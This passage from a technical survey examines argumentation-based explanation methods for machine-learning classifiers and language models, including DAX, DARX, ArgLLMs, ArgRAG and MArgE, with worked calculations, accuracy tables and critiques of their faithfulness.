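Even when the property holds, it covers only arguments with a single influence, and most films have several. It therefore guarantees the direction of an influence acting alone, but not how several influences combine.

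The framework's practical advantage is that users can respond to its explanations. If the program explains that it recommends the film mostly because of the director, the user can answer that directors do not matter. In the example, setting the weight for directors to 0 lowers the prediction from 0.219 to 0.125. *When factorization meets argumentation* (2024) criticises this line of recommenders for limited performance and for having to extract a sub-graph for each explanation. It proposes a model whose own calculation supplies the explanation, which would make the explanation intrinsic.

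### Opening up the layers of a neural network

SHAP leaves out everything between a classifier's inputs and its output. *Deep Argumentative Explanations* (Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2020) includes some of the parts in between in its explanations. The paper applies its three-step method, DAX, to a network that sorts news articles into four topics. The network reads up to 150 words, passes them through 20 filters that respond to short phrases, and combines the filters' outputs into a prediction.

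1. Choose the parts of the network to include. Here these are the words, the filters and the predicted topic, in three layers.
2. Decide which parts attack or support which. Albini and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, an existing technique that passes the prediction backwards through the network and divides it among the neurons that contributed. A positive share counts as support and a negative share as attack, and the size of the share determines the argument's strength.
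3. Choose what to show. The reader sees the three strongest supporters and the three strongest attackers. Each filter appears as a cloud of the training phrases that activate it most, and clicking on it reveals which words of the article support or attack it.

The researchers choose the properties they want before they choose the measure of strength. For the news classifier, one property is that an argument's strength equals the total strength of its supporters minus that of its attackers. If two filters support "Business" with strengths of 5 and 3 and another attacks it with a strength of 2, "Business" has a strength of 6. This calculation is easier to check than DF-QuAD's, but checking it requires the whole graph. One article produced a graph of 73 arguments, and the strengths of the few that the reader sees may not add up to the total.

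The choices differ for VGG16, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, where the layers are the pixels, the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer and the predicted class. One image produced a graph of 1,472,224 arguments, because a pixel becomes a separate argument for every filter it supports. The display shows only eight of the filters. In one example the network recognises an electric guitar, and one of the filters seems to respond to its strings. Albini and colleagues left out attacks here, partly for simplicity, so the reader cannot see what counted against "electric guitar".

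The COMPAS example uses a small network that predicts reoffending from data on criminal defendants, and adds a relation called critical support. An input critically supports a hidden neuron if the neuron would switch off without it, so a critical support tells the reader more than an ordinary one.

### What the tests of DAX measured

Albini and colleagues doubted the assumption, often made by researchers, that a faithful explanation should stay similar when the input and output do, because a network might reach similar outputs in different ways. To check, they made pairs of similar inputs by translating texts into French and back, adding noise to images and changing one feature of each defendant. They kept the pairs for which the predicted probability changed by less than 5 per cent. Within these pairs, the activations of the intermediate layers still differed by 19.2 to 41.3 per cent on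 average, depending on the network. An explanation that shows only inputs and outputs cannot reveal such differences.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, deep fidelity, which requires explanations to be similar when the inputs, outputs and intermediate activations are all similar. When they kept only pairs whose activations differed by less than 20 per cent, the average difference between the strengths of the intermediate arguments fell by 32.2 to 55.8 per cent.

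This is evidence that DAX's explanations vary with what happens inside the network, but not strong evidence that they identify the right causes. The strengths depend on the activations, so one would expect the two to change together. A more demanding test would switch off the filters that DAX ranks highest and check whether the prediction changes more than when other filters are switched off.

The method is fast enough for ordinary use. Preparing the pictures of VGG16's filters took up to 2 hours and 35 minutes, but this happens only once. After that, an explanation took 4.35 seconds for VGG16 and less than a millisecond for the COMPAS network, on one graphics card. An explanation for the news classifier takes about a second, because it needs a backward pass of about 50 milliseconds for each of the 20 filters. Lay participants in a user study could mostly interpret the word clouds, but this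 doesn't show that the word clouds are faithful.

### Explaining a classifier from the outside

DAX needs access to the network's neurons, which a company may refuse to reveal. The method that Prakken and Ratsma present in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* needs only inputs and outputs. It adapts research on how lawyers argue from precedents, treating a classifier's input as a new case and its output as the decision to justify.

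The method cites past cases, as AA-CBR does, but the classifier makes the decision and the cases only justify it. Unlike AA-CBR, it allows features with a range of values, such as income, and gives each such feature a tendency. For example, a higher income favours approving a loan.

Suppose a classifier refuses a loan to an applicant with a low income and a record of late payments. The side defending the refusal cites an earlier applicant with the same problems, whom the bank also refused. The other side replies that the new applicant has a steady job, which the earlier one lacked and which favours approval. The first side can answer that the new applicant also has larger debts, which offset this advantage. The debate gives the applicant specific points to dispute without anyone looking inside the classifier.

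Prakken and Ratsma tested the model on three datasets. The results suggested that it could work in practice but needs more development. A single decision can have many possible explanations, and each can involve too many features. The method also works only for decisions with two possible outcomes.

The method does not depend on the classifier's internals, which is also its main weakness as an explanation of how the classifier works. Two classifiers that always gave the same outputs would receive the same explanations, even if one relied on income and the other on a postcode that tracked income perfectly. The debate shows that a decision fits a pattern of earlier cases, which is useful to someone who wants to contest it, but the classifier may have reached the decision in another way.

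### Two agents argue about an image

Precedents work better for tabular data than for images. In *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, Kori, Rago and Toni (2025) explain an image classifier through a debate between two artificial agents that argue for different classes. Their arguments are features that the classifier extracts from the image, and the agents learn different strategies for choosing them. The agents also use a surrogate model trained to imitate the classifier.

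Each agent starts with a private framework of attacks and supports about the claim in dispute. The agents take turns adding a relation from their private framework to a shared one, and the other agent then adds that relation to its private framework. If an agent's score for the claim crosses a threshold, the agent changes sides. The debate is resolved if both agents end on the same side.

The exchange is "free" because the agents may disagree about whether one argument attacks or supports another. Kori and colleagues illustrate this with two agents choosing a pizzeria. The first favours a pizzeria because it is highly recommended. The second objects that the pizza has pineapple on it, but the first likes pineapple and so records the objection as a support. In earlier argumentative exchanges, all agents had to agree on which arguments were attacks and which were supports.

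Kori and colleagues tested the method with two types of classifier on two datasets. They measured how often the agents reached consensus and how often one persuaded the other, and used two further measures for faithfulness. They report that the debates were more faithful to the classifiers than conventional, non-argumentative explanations. The faithfulness results matter more here because two agents could agree and both be wrong about the classifier. The agents' freedom to disagree also makes the debate harder to interpret. If they disagree about a feature, both readings could have a basis in the classifier, since a feature might raise the probability of a class alongside some features and lower it alongside others. But the disagreement could also reflect only how the agents were trained, and the debate does not show which is the case.

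### When a plausible debate is not the model's reason

The main objection to all these methods is that people may believe a debate because it sounds reasonable, whether or not it describes the model. In *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation*, Albini, Rago and colleagues (2023) give the example of a medical system that predicts a high risk of disease and mentions the patient's high blood test value. The patient changes their lifestyle to lower it. If the system would have made the same prediction with a low value, this effort won't change the prediction. The patient may then stop trusting a system whose diagnosis was correct, or may never find out and go on trusting a misleading explanation.

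This has happened with methods that explain images by highlighting their important regions. Albini and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and others, which found that some of these methods produced convincing pictures that depended neither on the network's parameters nor on its training data.

Their reply to the objection is to define what an accurate explanation must satisfy and then build explanations that satisfy it. They take the term "descriptive accuracy" from Murdoch and colleagues, who use it for how well a method captures the relationships a model has learned. For classifiers that output probabilities, they define three versions:

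- Naive accuracy: for every variable given as a reason, changing that variable alone can change the probability of the result.
- Dialectical accuracy: changing a supporting variable to any other value lowers the probability of the result, and changing an attacking variable to any other value raises it.
- Structural accuracy: every arrow in the explanation corresponds to a direct dependence in the model.

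Their example is a chain of two small classifiers. The first uses currency devaluation, the housing market and the news cycle to predict a drop in consumer confidence. The second uses that prediction and the trend in share prices to predict a problematic external event. Every variable is either positive or negative. When all the inputs are positive, both predictions are positive, each with probability 0.60. Changing one variable at a time gives the following results:

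| Variable changed | Prediction | New probability | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| News cycle | Drop in confidence | 0.35 | Support |
| Housing market | Drop in confidence | 1 | Attack |
| Devaluation | Drop in confidence | 0.60 | None |
| Drop in confidence | External event | 0 | Support |
| Share prices | External event | 1 | Attack |

A dialectically accurate relational explanation, or DARX, consists of the four relations that pass this test. It omits devaluation because changing it makes no difference in this case. SHAP gives devaluation a score of +0.03 for the external event, which violates naive accuracy. The score is still calculated correctly, because SHAP averages over combinations of inputs in which devaluation does matter. For example, if the news cycle and the housing market were both negative, changing devaluation would lower the probability of the event from 0.60 to 0. A reader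 who takes SHAP's score as the effect of changing devaluation in this particular case, which is what DARX describes, will be misled.

Albini and colleagues measured how often such violations occur in 100 samples from each of seven datasets. They also tested LIME, which scores inputs by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near the case being explained. The share of reasons that violated dialectical accuracy ranged from 16 to 94 per cent for SHAP and from 17 to 99 per cent for LIME.

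Some of these figures reflect a strict definition, under which a feature's value supports a result only if every alternative value would make that result less likely. If the sky is clear, and cloud would lower the probability of a result but a storm would raise it, "clear" counts as neither a support nor an attack. On two datasets, every reason that SHAP and LIME gave also violated structural accuracy. But these methods connect inputs directly to outputs, so they fail this condition whenever a model has intermediate steps. When Albini and colleagues applied them one step at a time, the structural violations disappeared by design, but between 21 and 82 per cent of the reasons still violated dialectical accuracy on the four datasets with intermediate steps.

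### What the guarantee covers

A DARX satisfies all three versions of descriptive accuracy because the program includes only relations that pass the tests. It is also quick to compute, since the time grows in proportion to the total number of values the variables can take.

The guarantee applies to classifiers whose variables each take a finite number of values and whose dependency structure is known, such as Bayesian networks and chains of simpler classifiers. In a chain, it covers the links between classifiers but not how each one works. Albini and colleagues leave chains of neural networks to future work, so the guarantee does not extend to DAX or to debates about images. It also holds only for the input being explained, since a variable that supports a prediction for one input may attack it for another.

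Within those limits, the guarantee resembles soundness without completeness, because it rules out false reasons but not missing ones. An explanation with no arrows would satisfy all three definitions. A DARX does better, because it includes every direct dependence that passes the test. But the test changes only one variable at a time, so, like a removal score, it misses reasons that can replace each other. Suppose a classifier predicts a fire if it detects smoke or heat, and it detects both. Changing either one alone doesn't change the prediction, so the DARX omits both and gives no reason for predicting a fire. SHAP would divide the credit between smoke and heat. That would violate the definition of naive accuracy, though most people would find SHAP's explanation better.

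## The case for hybrids: a statistical model supplies the arguments, a symbolic procedure decides

A post-hoc explanation has to recover reasons from a model that works in some other way and can miss some of them, as DARX missed the smoke and the heat. AA-CBR avoids this because it decides by argumentation, but it cannot process an image or a paragraph of text until another program has extracted the features. In a hybrid, a statistical model, usually a neural network, processes the input and supplies the arguments, and an argumentation semantics then determines the decision. Supporters hope to combine a neural network's ability to handle almost any text with a decision that people can check and correct.

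### Two meanings of "hybrid"

In the 2021 survey, a "hybrid" system is one that falls into more than one of the survey's three categories, such as a system that reasons by argumentation but needs an approximate description of one of its parts. More often, the word means a system that combines symbolic reasoning with a statistical model, also called a neurosymbolic system. The two meanings are independent, since a planner with no statistical model could still fall into more than one of the survey's categories. All the systems in this section contain a statistical model, and most also fall into more than one category.

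Either component of a hybrid can make the decision. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2026) describes two general designs. In one, symbolic rules feed, monitor and guard a neural network, which still produces the answer. In the other, the network translates the input for a symbolic system, which produces the answer. The paper uses the second design for a Danish chatbot about Covid-19 guidelines, in which a language model talks to the citizen and a rule engine works out what the guidelines require. As with most argumentative hybrids, the reason for this choice is that someone has to be able to trace the answer to explicit reasons, although the engine itself does not use argumentation.

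Rago, Čyras and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentation and Machine Learning*, sort combinations of the two fields into three kinds:

- Segmented: the outputs of one component are the inputs of the other. Carstens and Toni use this design to classify tweets and film reviews as positive or negative. An ordinary classifier supplies base scores, arguments about features of the sentence affect each class, and the class with the greatest final strength wins. This improved the classifiers' accuracy.
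- Synergistic: the two components merge into one model. Riveret and colleagues merge probabilistic argumentation with a restricted Boltzmann machine, a neural network that learns which values tend to occur together.
- Approximated: one component shadows the other at a chosen level of detail. Ayoobi and colleagues record which actions succeeded in which conditions, turn the records into arguments, and normally use the grounded extension to select the next action.

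Rago and colleagues warn that the boundaries are not clear-cut. In Ayoobi's system, for example, argumentation arguably replaces a conventional learning algorithm instead of mirroring one.

Most hybrids that use language models are segmented. This suits explanation because everything the language model passes to the symbolic component is written down as arguments, relations and scores.

### How an argumentative language model reaches a verdict

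Freedman and colleagues designed argumentative large language models, or ArgLLMs, for claim verification, the task of deciding whether a statement is true or false. The procedure has three steps:

1. Generation. One prompt asks a language model for a short argument supporting the claim, and another asks for one attacking it. The model may answer "N/A" if it finds no convincing argument. At depth 1 the graph therefore has at most three arguments, including the claim. At depth 2 the program also requests a supporter and an attacker for each of the two new arguments, for a total of up to seven.
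2. Scoring. A further prompt asks the same model how confident it is, from 0 to 100 per cent, that each argument makes a compelling case. The answer becomes the argument's base score. The claim itself starts either at a neutral 0.5 or at the model's confidence that it is true.
3. Calculation. DF-QuAD computes the claim's final strength. The verdict is "true" if the strength is above 0.5 and "false" otherwise.

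One of their examples is the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. A model called Mixtral wrote a supporter, that the works were once controversial, and scored it 0.85. It also wrote an attacker about the lack of precise historical records and scored it 0.70. From a neutral start, the claim's strength would be:

0.5 + (1 − 0.5) × (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.575

Freedman and colleagues report 0.75, which fits a starting score of about 0.7. The verdict is "true" in both cases. The verdict was "false" when they asked the model for a direct answer and when they used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning first.

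A second layer of arguments can reverse a verdict. The earlier claim, with a base score of 0.5, a supporter at 0.8 and an attacker at 0.6, has a strength of 0.6 at depth 1, so the verdict is "true". If the supporter then gets an attacker at 0.6 and a supporter at 0.3, its strength falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.56. If the arguments about the original attacker cancel out, that attacker stays at 0.6. The claim's strength then drops to 0.48, and the verdict becomes "false".

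From a neutral start, the claim counts as true exactly when its supporter ends up stronger than its attacker. The same rule holds under the quadratic energy semantics, so at depth 1 the two semantics gave identical accuracy for every model and dataset that Freedman and colleagues tested from a neutral start.

The model's score for the claim can outweigh this comparison when it is used as the starting score. If the model rates the claim at 0.9, its supporter at 0.5 and its attacker at 0.9, the claim's strength is 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.54, so the verdict is "true" even though the attacker is much stronger than the supporter.

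### Accuracy on three sets of claims

Freedman and colleagues built their tests from three existing question sets. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, StrategyQA requires several steps of inference, and MedQA comes from medical board exams. They turned each set into 500 claims, half of them true. They tested seven mostly small models available in 2024: Mistral 7B, Mixtral, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. They also tested the larger GPT-4o on the medical claims. The table gives some of the results as percentages of correct verdicts, with ArgLLMs at depth 1.

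| Claims from | Model | Direct question | Chain-of-thought | ArgLLM, claim starts at 0.5 | ArgLLM, model scores claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Mixtral | 77 | 76 | 72 | 81 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4o mini | 78 | 79 | 74 | 81 |
| StrategyQA | Mixtral | 68 | 64 | 62 | 68 |
| StrategyQA | GPT-4o mini | 77 | 75 | 66 | 74 |
| MedQA | Mixtral | 60 | 61 | 59 | 61 |
| MedQA | GPT-4o mini | 74 | 72 | 62 | 71 |
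| MedQA | GPT-4o | 85 | 85 | 74 | 83 |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform about as well as chain-of-thought. That conclusion is fair for the versions in which the model also scores the claim. When the claim starts with a neutral score, the arguments alone decide, and at depth 1 these ArgLLMs did worse than asking the model directly in 21 of the 22 combinations of model and dataset. Models in late 2026 are much stronger, so these results are a poor guide to how an ArgLLM would perform now.

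### Changing a verdict by editing the graph

Anyone can object to a chatbot's answer, but nothing guarantees that the objection will move the next answer in the right direction. ArgLLMs do offer a guarantee of this kind, which Freedman and colleagues call contestability. They call an argument "pro" if its route to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd. They then define two properties:

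- Base score contestability: raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and raising that of a con argument never raises it.
- Argument relation contestability: adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and adding a con argument never raises it.

They prove that DF-QuAD has both properties, but "never lowers" also holds when there is no effect at all. The quadratic energy semantics satisfies stricter versions, as it does for monotonicity.

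In one of their examples, Mixtral wrongly judged a StrategyQA claim false because it gave the attacking argument a score of 0.9. A user spots a fallacy in that argument and lowers its score to 0.5, and the verdict changes to "true". To see how, suppose the claim starts at 0.5 and its supporter has a score of 0.7:

before: 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.4
after: 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.6

The guarantee covers the direction of the change but not its size, so a justified correction may be too small to change the verdict. It also applies to mistaken corrections. If the attacker had been sound, the same edit would have turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

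*ArgLLM-App* (2026) puts this kind of editing into an interactive system. But editing one graph does not change the language model, which may produce the same fallacy for the next user. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) addresses this by building trees of arguments about decision options that can be reused in later cases, so a correction need not be repeated for each one.

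### Arguments from retrieved documents

An ArgLLM's arguments come from the language model's memory, which may be wrong. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) takes them from documents instead. It adapts retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches for relevant passages and a language model answers from them. Ordinary RAG can give wrong answers when the passages are irrelevant or contradict one another.

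In ArgRAG, the claim and the five or ten best-matching passages become arguments, all with a base score of 0.5. A language model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and the program deletes the irrelevant ones. The model then identifies which of the remaining passages support or contradict each other, and these relations run in both directions. The quadratic energy semantics computes the strengths. With v₀ as the base score, its formulas are:

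E = sum of supporters' strengths − sum of attackers' strengths
h(x) = x² / (1 + x²) if x > 0, otherwise 0
strength = v₀ + (1 − v₀) × h(E) − v₀ × h(−E)

Zhu and colleagues illustrate contestation with a claim that has two supporting passages and one contradicting passage. ArgRAG accepts the claim. A user who knows that the first supporting passage reports a poor study and the contradicting passage a good one changes their base scores to 0.1 and 0.9. The three passages then settle at strengths of 0.09, 0.5 and 0.89, so E is −0.30 and the claim's strength is:

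0.5 − 0.5 × (0.30² / (1 + 0.30²)) = 0.46

ArgRAG now rejects the claim. The edit also shows a weakness of equal base scores, because a careless study counts as much as a careful one until somebody intervenes.

Zhu and colleagues tested ArgRAG on two sets of claims. PubHealth contains claims about public health, tested with passages from Wikipedia. RAGuard contains claims by US presidential candidates, tested with passages from Reddit discussions. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The two retrieval methods used ten passages per claim.

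| Dataset | Model | No retrieval | Ordinary RAG | ArgRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubHealth | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 73.5 | 83.8 |
| PubHealth | GPT-4o mini | 84.0 | 72.2 | 85.5 |
| PubHealth | GPT-4.1 mini | 83.8 | 67.0 | 89.8 |
| RAGuard | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.8 | 69.7 | 80.4 |
| RAGuard | GPT-4o mini | 77.1 | 71.3 | 81.3 |
| RAGuard | GPT-4.1 mini | 72.5 | 71.6 | 80.4 |

Ordinary RAG made every model less accurate than it was without retrieval, while ArgRAG improved them all. ArgRAG's improvement was smaller without the relations between passages, especially on RAGuard, where the evidence is more contradictory. The choice between DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and a third semantics made little difference.

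When the language model labels every passage irrelevant, ArgRAG asks it for a direct answer, which has no argument graph to explain it. A passage can also contain several arguments, some of which contradict each other, but ArgRAG treats each passage as a single argument. Zhu and colleagues plan to split passages into smaller arguments.

### Several language models, one graph

Using several models also reduces dependence on any one model's memory. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini, which each write up to three arguments about a claim. The program merges the resulting trees. A stronger model, GPT-4o mini, then scores every argument for relevance, factuality and ambiguity by picking one of seven verbal labels, from "certain" to "uncertain", which the program converts to a number. Finally, DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength.

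Using a different model to score the arguments lets the system discount a bad argument that the model that wrote it would have rated highly. In an example about American college attendance, GPT-4o mini gave two of the arguments scores of only 0.05, so they had almost no effect. The claim reached a strength of 0.837 and MArgE correctly judged it true, whereas GPT-4o mini judged it false with chain-of-thought reasoning.

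The depth-2 version of MArgE, with GPT-4o mini also scoring the claim itself, was right on 83.7 per cent of claims from TruthfulQA, 80.4 per cent from StrategyQA and 73.3 per cent from MedQA. GPT-4o mini alone was right on 80.2, 79.4 and 76.0 per cent. MArgE was therefore slightly more accurate on the first two datasets but less accurate on MedQA, where Ng and colleagues suspect that the small models lacked specialist medical knowledge.

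They also compared MArgE with a free-form debate, in which two models argue and GPT-4o mini judges. With Llama and Phi on the TruthfulQA claims, the debate's accuracy ranged from 59.4 to 84.2 per cent depending on which model took which role. MArgE has no such roles to assign and reached about 82 per cent with the same two models. However, at depth 1 GPT-4o mini had to process about eight times as much text for MArgE as for the debate, mainly because the program sent a separate prompt for each argument.

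### What the graph leaves unexplained

The main objection to all these systems is that the graph shows exactly how the scores lead to the verdict, but not why the language model produced those arguments and scores. Freedman and colleagues compare an ArgLLM to a decision tree, whose rules are a faithful explanation of what it does. But a decision tree's rules stay the same from one case to the next, so people can inspect them once and know how the tree will treat a new case. An ArgLLM gets new arguments and scores for every claim from a model that nobody can inspect in this way.

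The disagreement over how to classify ArgRAG has the same source. Zhu and colleagues call its reasoning inherently interpretable, while *Neurosymbolic Retrievers for Retrieval-augmented Generation* (2026) associates it with post-hoc explainability and points out that the retrieval remains uninterpretable. In the survey's terms, ArgRAG is intrinsic once the graph is built, but the graph does not explain why the search program found these passages or why the language model labelled them as it did.

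The language model's unexplained choice of arguments can settle the outcome. If an ArgLLM's claim starts at 0.5 and the language model offers a supporter but answers "N/A" when asked for an attacker, the verdict is "true" however weak the supporter is. A reader who sees a graph with no attackers cannot tell whether there are none or the model failed to generate one.

When the language model also scores the claim, the arguments may add little to a judgement it has already made. Freedman and colleagues tested that judgement alone by asking the model the same confidence question that sets the claim's base score. Adding a supporter and an attacker raised accuracy by only about a third of a percentage point, averaged over the 22 combinations of model and dataset. In MArgE, letting GPT-4o mini score the claim as well as the arguments raised accuracy by about 13 points. The graph displays the claim's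 base score, which may be its most important number, but a reader who looks only at the arguments will miss it.

This pattern persists with newer models. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, tested ArgLLMs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on six datasets of debates and discussions, where the task is to predict outcomes such as which side won or how the US Supreme Court ruled. ArgLLMs were right in 65.7 per cent of cases at depth 1 and 64.6 per cent at depth 2, compared with 74.4 per cent when the model was asked directly. The paper's own method, Qnt-Arg, generates arguments from the viewpoints of the actual speakers and reached 78.4 per cent. It takes the claim's starting score from a separate model built to choose between given answers. That model reached 77.0 per cent alone, so the arguments and the semantics together added 1.4 percentage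 points.

### How reliable are the scores?

A QBAF fixes the range of its base scores, but an assessor has to assign their values. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) makes this point about the QBAF it uses to record decisions about AI-generated descriptions of data. In an ArgLLM, the assessor is a language model, so the verdict is only as reliable as the model's estimates of its own confidence.

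*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of measuring this confidence. The simplest is to ask the model for a number, as the original ArgLLMs do. The other three, semantic entropy, eccentricity and LUQ, generate several responses and measure how much they differ, on the theory that more variation means less confidence. Zhou and colleagues tried the methods with three models, three datasets and four versions of ArgLLMs, making 36 configurations.

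Asking for a number was the best of the four methods in 25 configurations and not significantly worse than the best in the other 11. This is useful for ArgLLMs because the method also takes the least computation. But with the claim starting at 0.5, its accuracy was only 57 to 76 per cent, on claims where guessing would achieve 50 per cent.

The results also show how much depends on the scoring method. For Gemma 2 on the StrategyQA claims, at depth 1, accuracy was:

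| Scoring method | Claim starts at 0.5 | Model scores claim |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a number | 65.6 | 70.8 |
| LUQ | 52.6 | 67.2 |
| Semantic entropy | 46.6 | 66.6 |
| Eccentricity | 46.4 | 63.4 |

When the claim started with a neutral score, two of the methods did worse than guessing. Their graphs would have looked as precise as any others, and DF-QuAD would have evaluated them just as faithfully. Once the model also scored the claim, accuracy rose above 63 per cent for every method, so an accurate score for the claim can hide bad scores for the arguments. Zhou and colleagues used fairly small models and ran each experiment once. They also suspect that converting the three sampling methods' outputs to a scale from 0 to 1 made those methods look worse.

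The wording of the prompts also affects accuracy. Before their main tests, Freedman and colleagues tried nine combinations of prompts for writing and scoring arguments. With Mixtral on 200 TruthfulQA claims, from a neutral start at depth 1, accuracy ranged from 56 to 77 per cent. They sensibly chose the prompts that did best on average across models and datasets, but the finished graph doesn't show that different wording might have changed the verdict.

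Replacing the language model's confidence with another number does not necessarily help. A search program's relevance score, for example, can be high for a passage that closely matches the words of a claim but is wrong. When Zhu and colleagues used these scores as base scores in ArgRAG, accuracy was lower than when every passage had a base score of 0.5.

### Better scores through training

One reply to the objection is to improve the scores. *ARGORA* (2026) has a language model rate each argument on three criteria and averages the ratings. Its instructions to the model are meant to keep scores from clustering at the extremes, and it rules out scores of exactly 0 and 1.

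Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, go further and train the language models for the task. One model generates any number of supporting and attacking arguments, and another scores them. The claim's base score is fixed at 0.5, so it does not depend on a model's direct assessment of the claim. DF-QuAD then computes the claim's strength, and two thresholds determine whether the result is "false", "uncertain" or "true".

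Training compares the claim's calculated strength with a target of 1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one and 0.5 for an uncertain one. Since DF-QuAD is differentiable, the program can calculate how a small change in each base score would affect the error, and it adjusts the scoring model accordingly. A further term penalises the scoring model for giving different scores to paraphrases of the same argument. The writing model is trained by reinforcement learning. For a true claim, the reward is highest if the strength reaches the upper threshold, and decreases the further the strength falls below it.

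On two datasets, this method beat the other argumentative methods and was competitive with models that predict the verdict directly. It moves from a purely segmented design towards a synergistic one, because the semantics now shapes the language models as well as evaluating their output. Related research trains argument graphs themselves by gradient descent.

However, training on verdicts does not guarantee good arguments. The writing model's reward depends on the claim's final strength and the correct label, so a false but convincing argument for a true claim can receive as much reward as a sound one. The scores may also stop measuring argument quality. With five supporters at 0.8 and four attackers at 0.6, DF-QuAD combines the supporters to 0.9997 and the attackers to 0.9744, which leaves the claim at 0.513, probably in the "uncertain" range. The scoring model could learn to lower its scores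 for good attackers, which would improve the verdict but lead a reader to conclude wrongly that the attackers were weak.

Freedman and colleagues describe the verdict as faithful "by construction, to the arguments and scores". This is accurate, but narrower than claiming that the verdict is faithful to everything the language models computed.

### Source links, retrieval and human correction

Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) reply differently in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*. They want people and machines to reason together in a graph that both can change, which makes an argument's origin less important than whether someone can check it. In their proposed design, a language model generates arguments and a formal solver evaluates them. Each argument links to its source passage, and when a person changes the graph, the solver recalculates everything that depends on the change.

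Their example is a system that recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a condition and the drug treats that condition effectively. A physician adds an argument that the patient has a contraindication, which attacks the argument about effective treatment. The solver recalculates, and the system may then recommend avoiding the drug. The physician can see that the language model's argument omits the contraindication without knowing why the model proposed the drug.

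This reply is strong where people can judge an argument on its merits. Lawyers and scientists often assess arguments without knowing how someone came up with them. The reply is weaker for scores. A physician can check whether a drug treats a condition, but there is no comparable way to check whether the argument deserves 0.8 or 0.7. MArgE's verbal labels make the scores easier to discuss, though the program still has to turn each label into a number.

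Source links have a similar limit. They let a reader check that a document contains an argument, and so catch arguments that the language model invented, but they don't show which other documents the search program did not retrieve. In ArgRAG, a reader who sees only the final graph also cannot check the passages that the language model classified as irrelevant, so a useful tool would keep a list of them.

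Human correction works only if people notice the mistakes. Vasileiou and colleagues ask whether people can find errors easily, and whether inspecting and correcting the arguments might take longer than doing the work unaided. Answering these questions requires user studies.

In some newer systems, the language model again makes the final decision. Qlt-Arg, the second method that Han and colleagues propose, treats retrieved passages as arguments and lets the more credible of two contradictory passages attack the other. It computes the grounded extension and passes it to a language model, which gives the answer. A version that filters out the rejected passages beat ordinary RAG in all six settings they tested, reaching 80.5 per cent on one dataset of fact-checked claims and 87.5 per cent on another.

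The main version of Qlt-Arg follows the design in which symbolic reasoning feeds a neural network. Its language model receives every passage, with its credibility score and a note of which passages the semantics accepted, but can ignore the note. The grounded extension therefore explains the note, but not necessarily the model's answer. ArgRAG was less accurate than ordinary RAG on some of the same datasets, so a designer may have to choose between a more accurate system and one whose graph determines the verdict.

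### Arguing about a stand-in for a simulation

In engineering, too, an argument graph could be faithful to one component and uninformative about another. Simulating the airflow around a wing can take so much computing that engineers train a surrogate model, a fast statistical imitation of the simulator, on the results of a limited number of runs. They can then explore thousands of designs with the surrogate.

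Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, review ways of explaining surrogate models, from analyses of which inputs matter most overall to scores for each input's effect on a single prediction. They caution that surrogates obscure how the inputs drive the physical result by adding their own uncertainty and assumptions. An explanation can therefore describe the surrogate accurately but misdescribe the simulator, and this would also apply to an argument graph built on a surrogate.

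Suppose engineers simulate a wing only at angles of up to 10 degrees to the airflow, where a steeper angle gives more lift. A surrogate model trained on these runs may predict even more lift at 20 degrees, and an argument graph built on it would show the steep angle as supporting high lift. The graph would describe the surrogate correctly, but many wings stall before 20 degrees and lose lift, which a simulator that models stalling would show.

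Unlike users of an ArgLLM, engineers can check the surrogate by running the simulator again at the design in question and comparing the results. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) proposes metrics for comparing explanations of the surrogate with explanations of the original simulator. Where the explanations differ, engineers know which further simulations to run before they retrain the surrogate.

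## Does reasoning by argument cost accuracy?

Designers of hybrids use an argument graph to make decisions so that people can check them, and they need to know how much accuracy this loses. ArgLLMs usually lost accuracy when their decisions came from the arguments alone, but those results also depend on prompts and on a language model's scores. AA-CBR, which treats past cases as arguments, allows a cleaner comparison. Since 2018, researchers have replaced its hand-made parts with learned ones and tested several versions on the same datasets.

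### A network picks the features

Symbolic AA-CBR requires someone to remove unhelpful features beforehand. Cocarascu, Čyras and Toni (2018), in *Explanatory predictions with artificial neural networks and argumentation*, automated this step with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it into a small hidden layer. Their system, ANNA, averages the weights that connect each feature to the hidden layer, keeps the features with the highest averages, and passes the trimmed cases to AA-CBR.

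They tested ANNA on 8,124 mushrooms with 22 attributes, such as odour and cap colour. Each possible value of an attribute is a yes-or-no feature, which makes 126 features, and ANNA kept 22. It reached an F1 score of about 0.96, against 0.87 to 0.88 for an ordinary neural network. (F1 combines precision, the share of a program's positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of real positives that it finds.)

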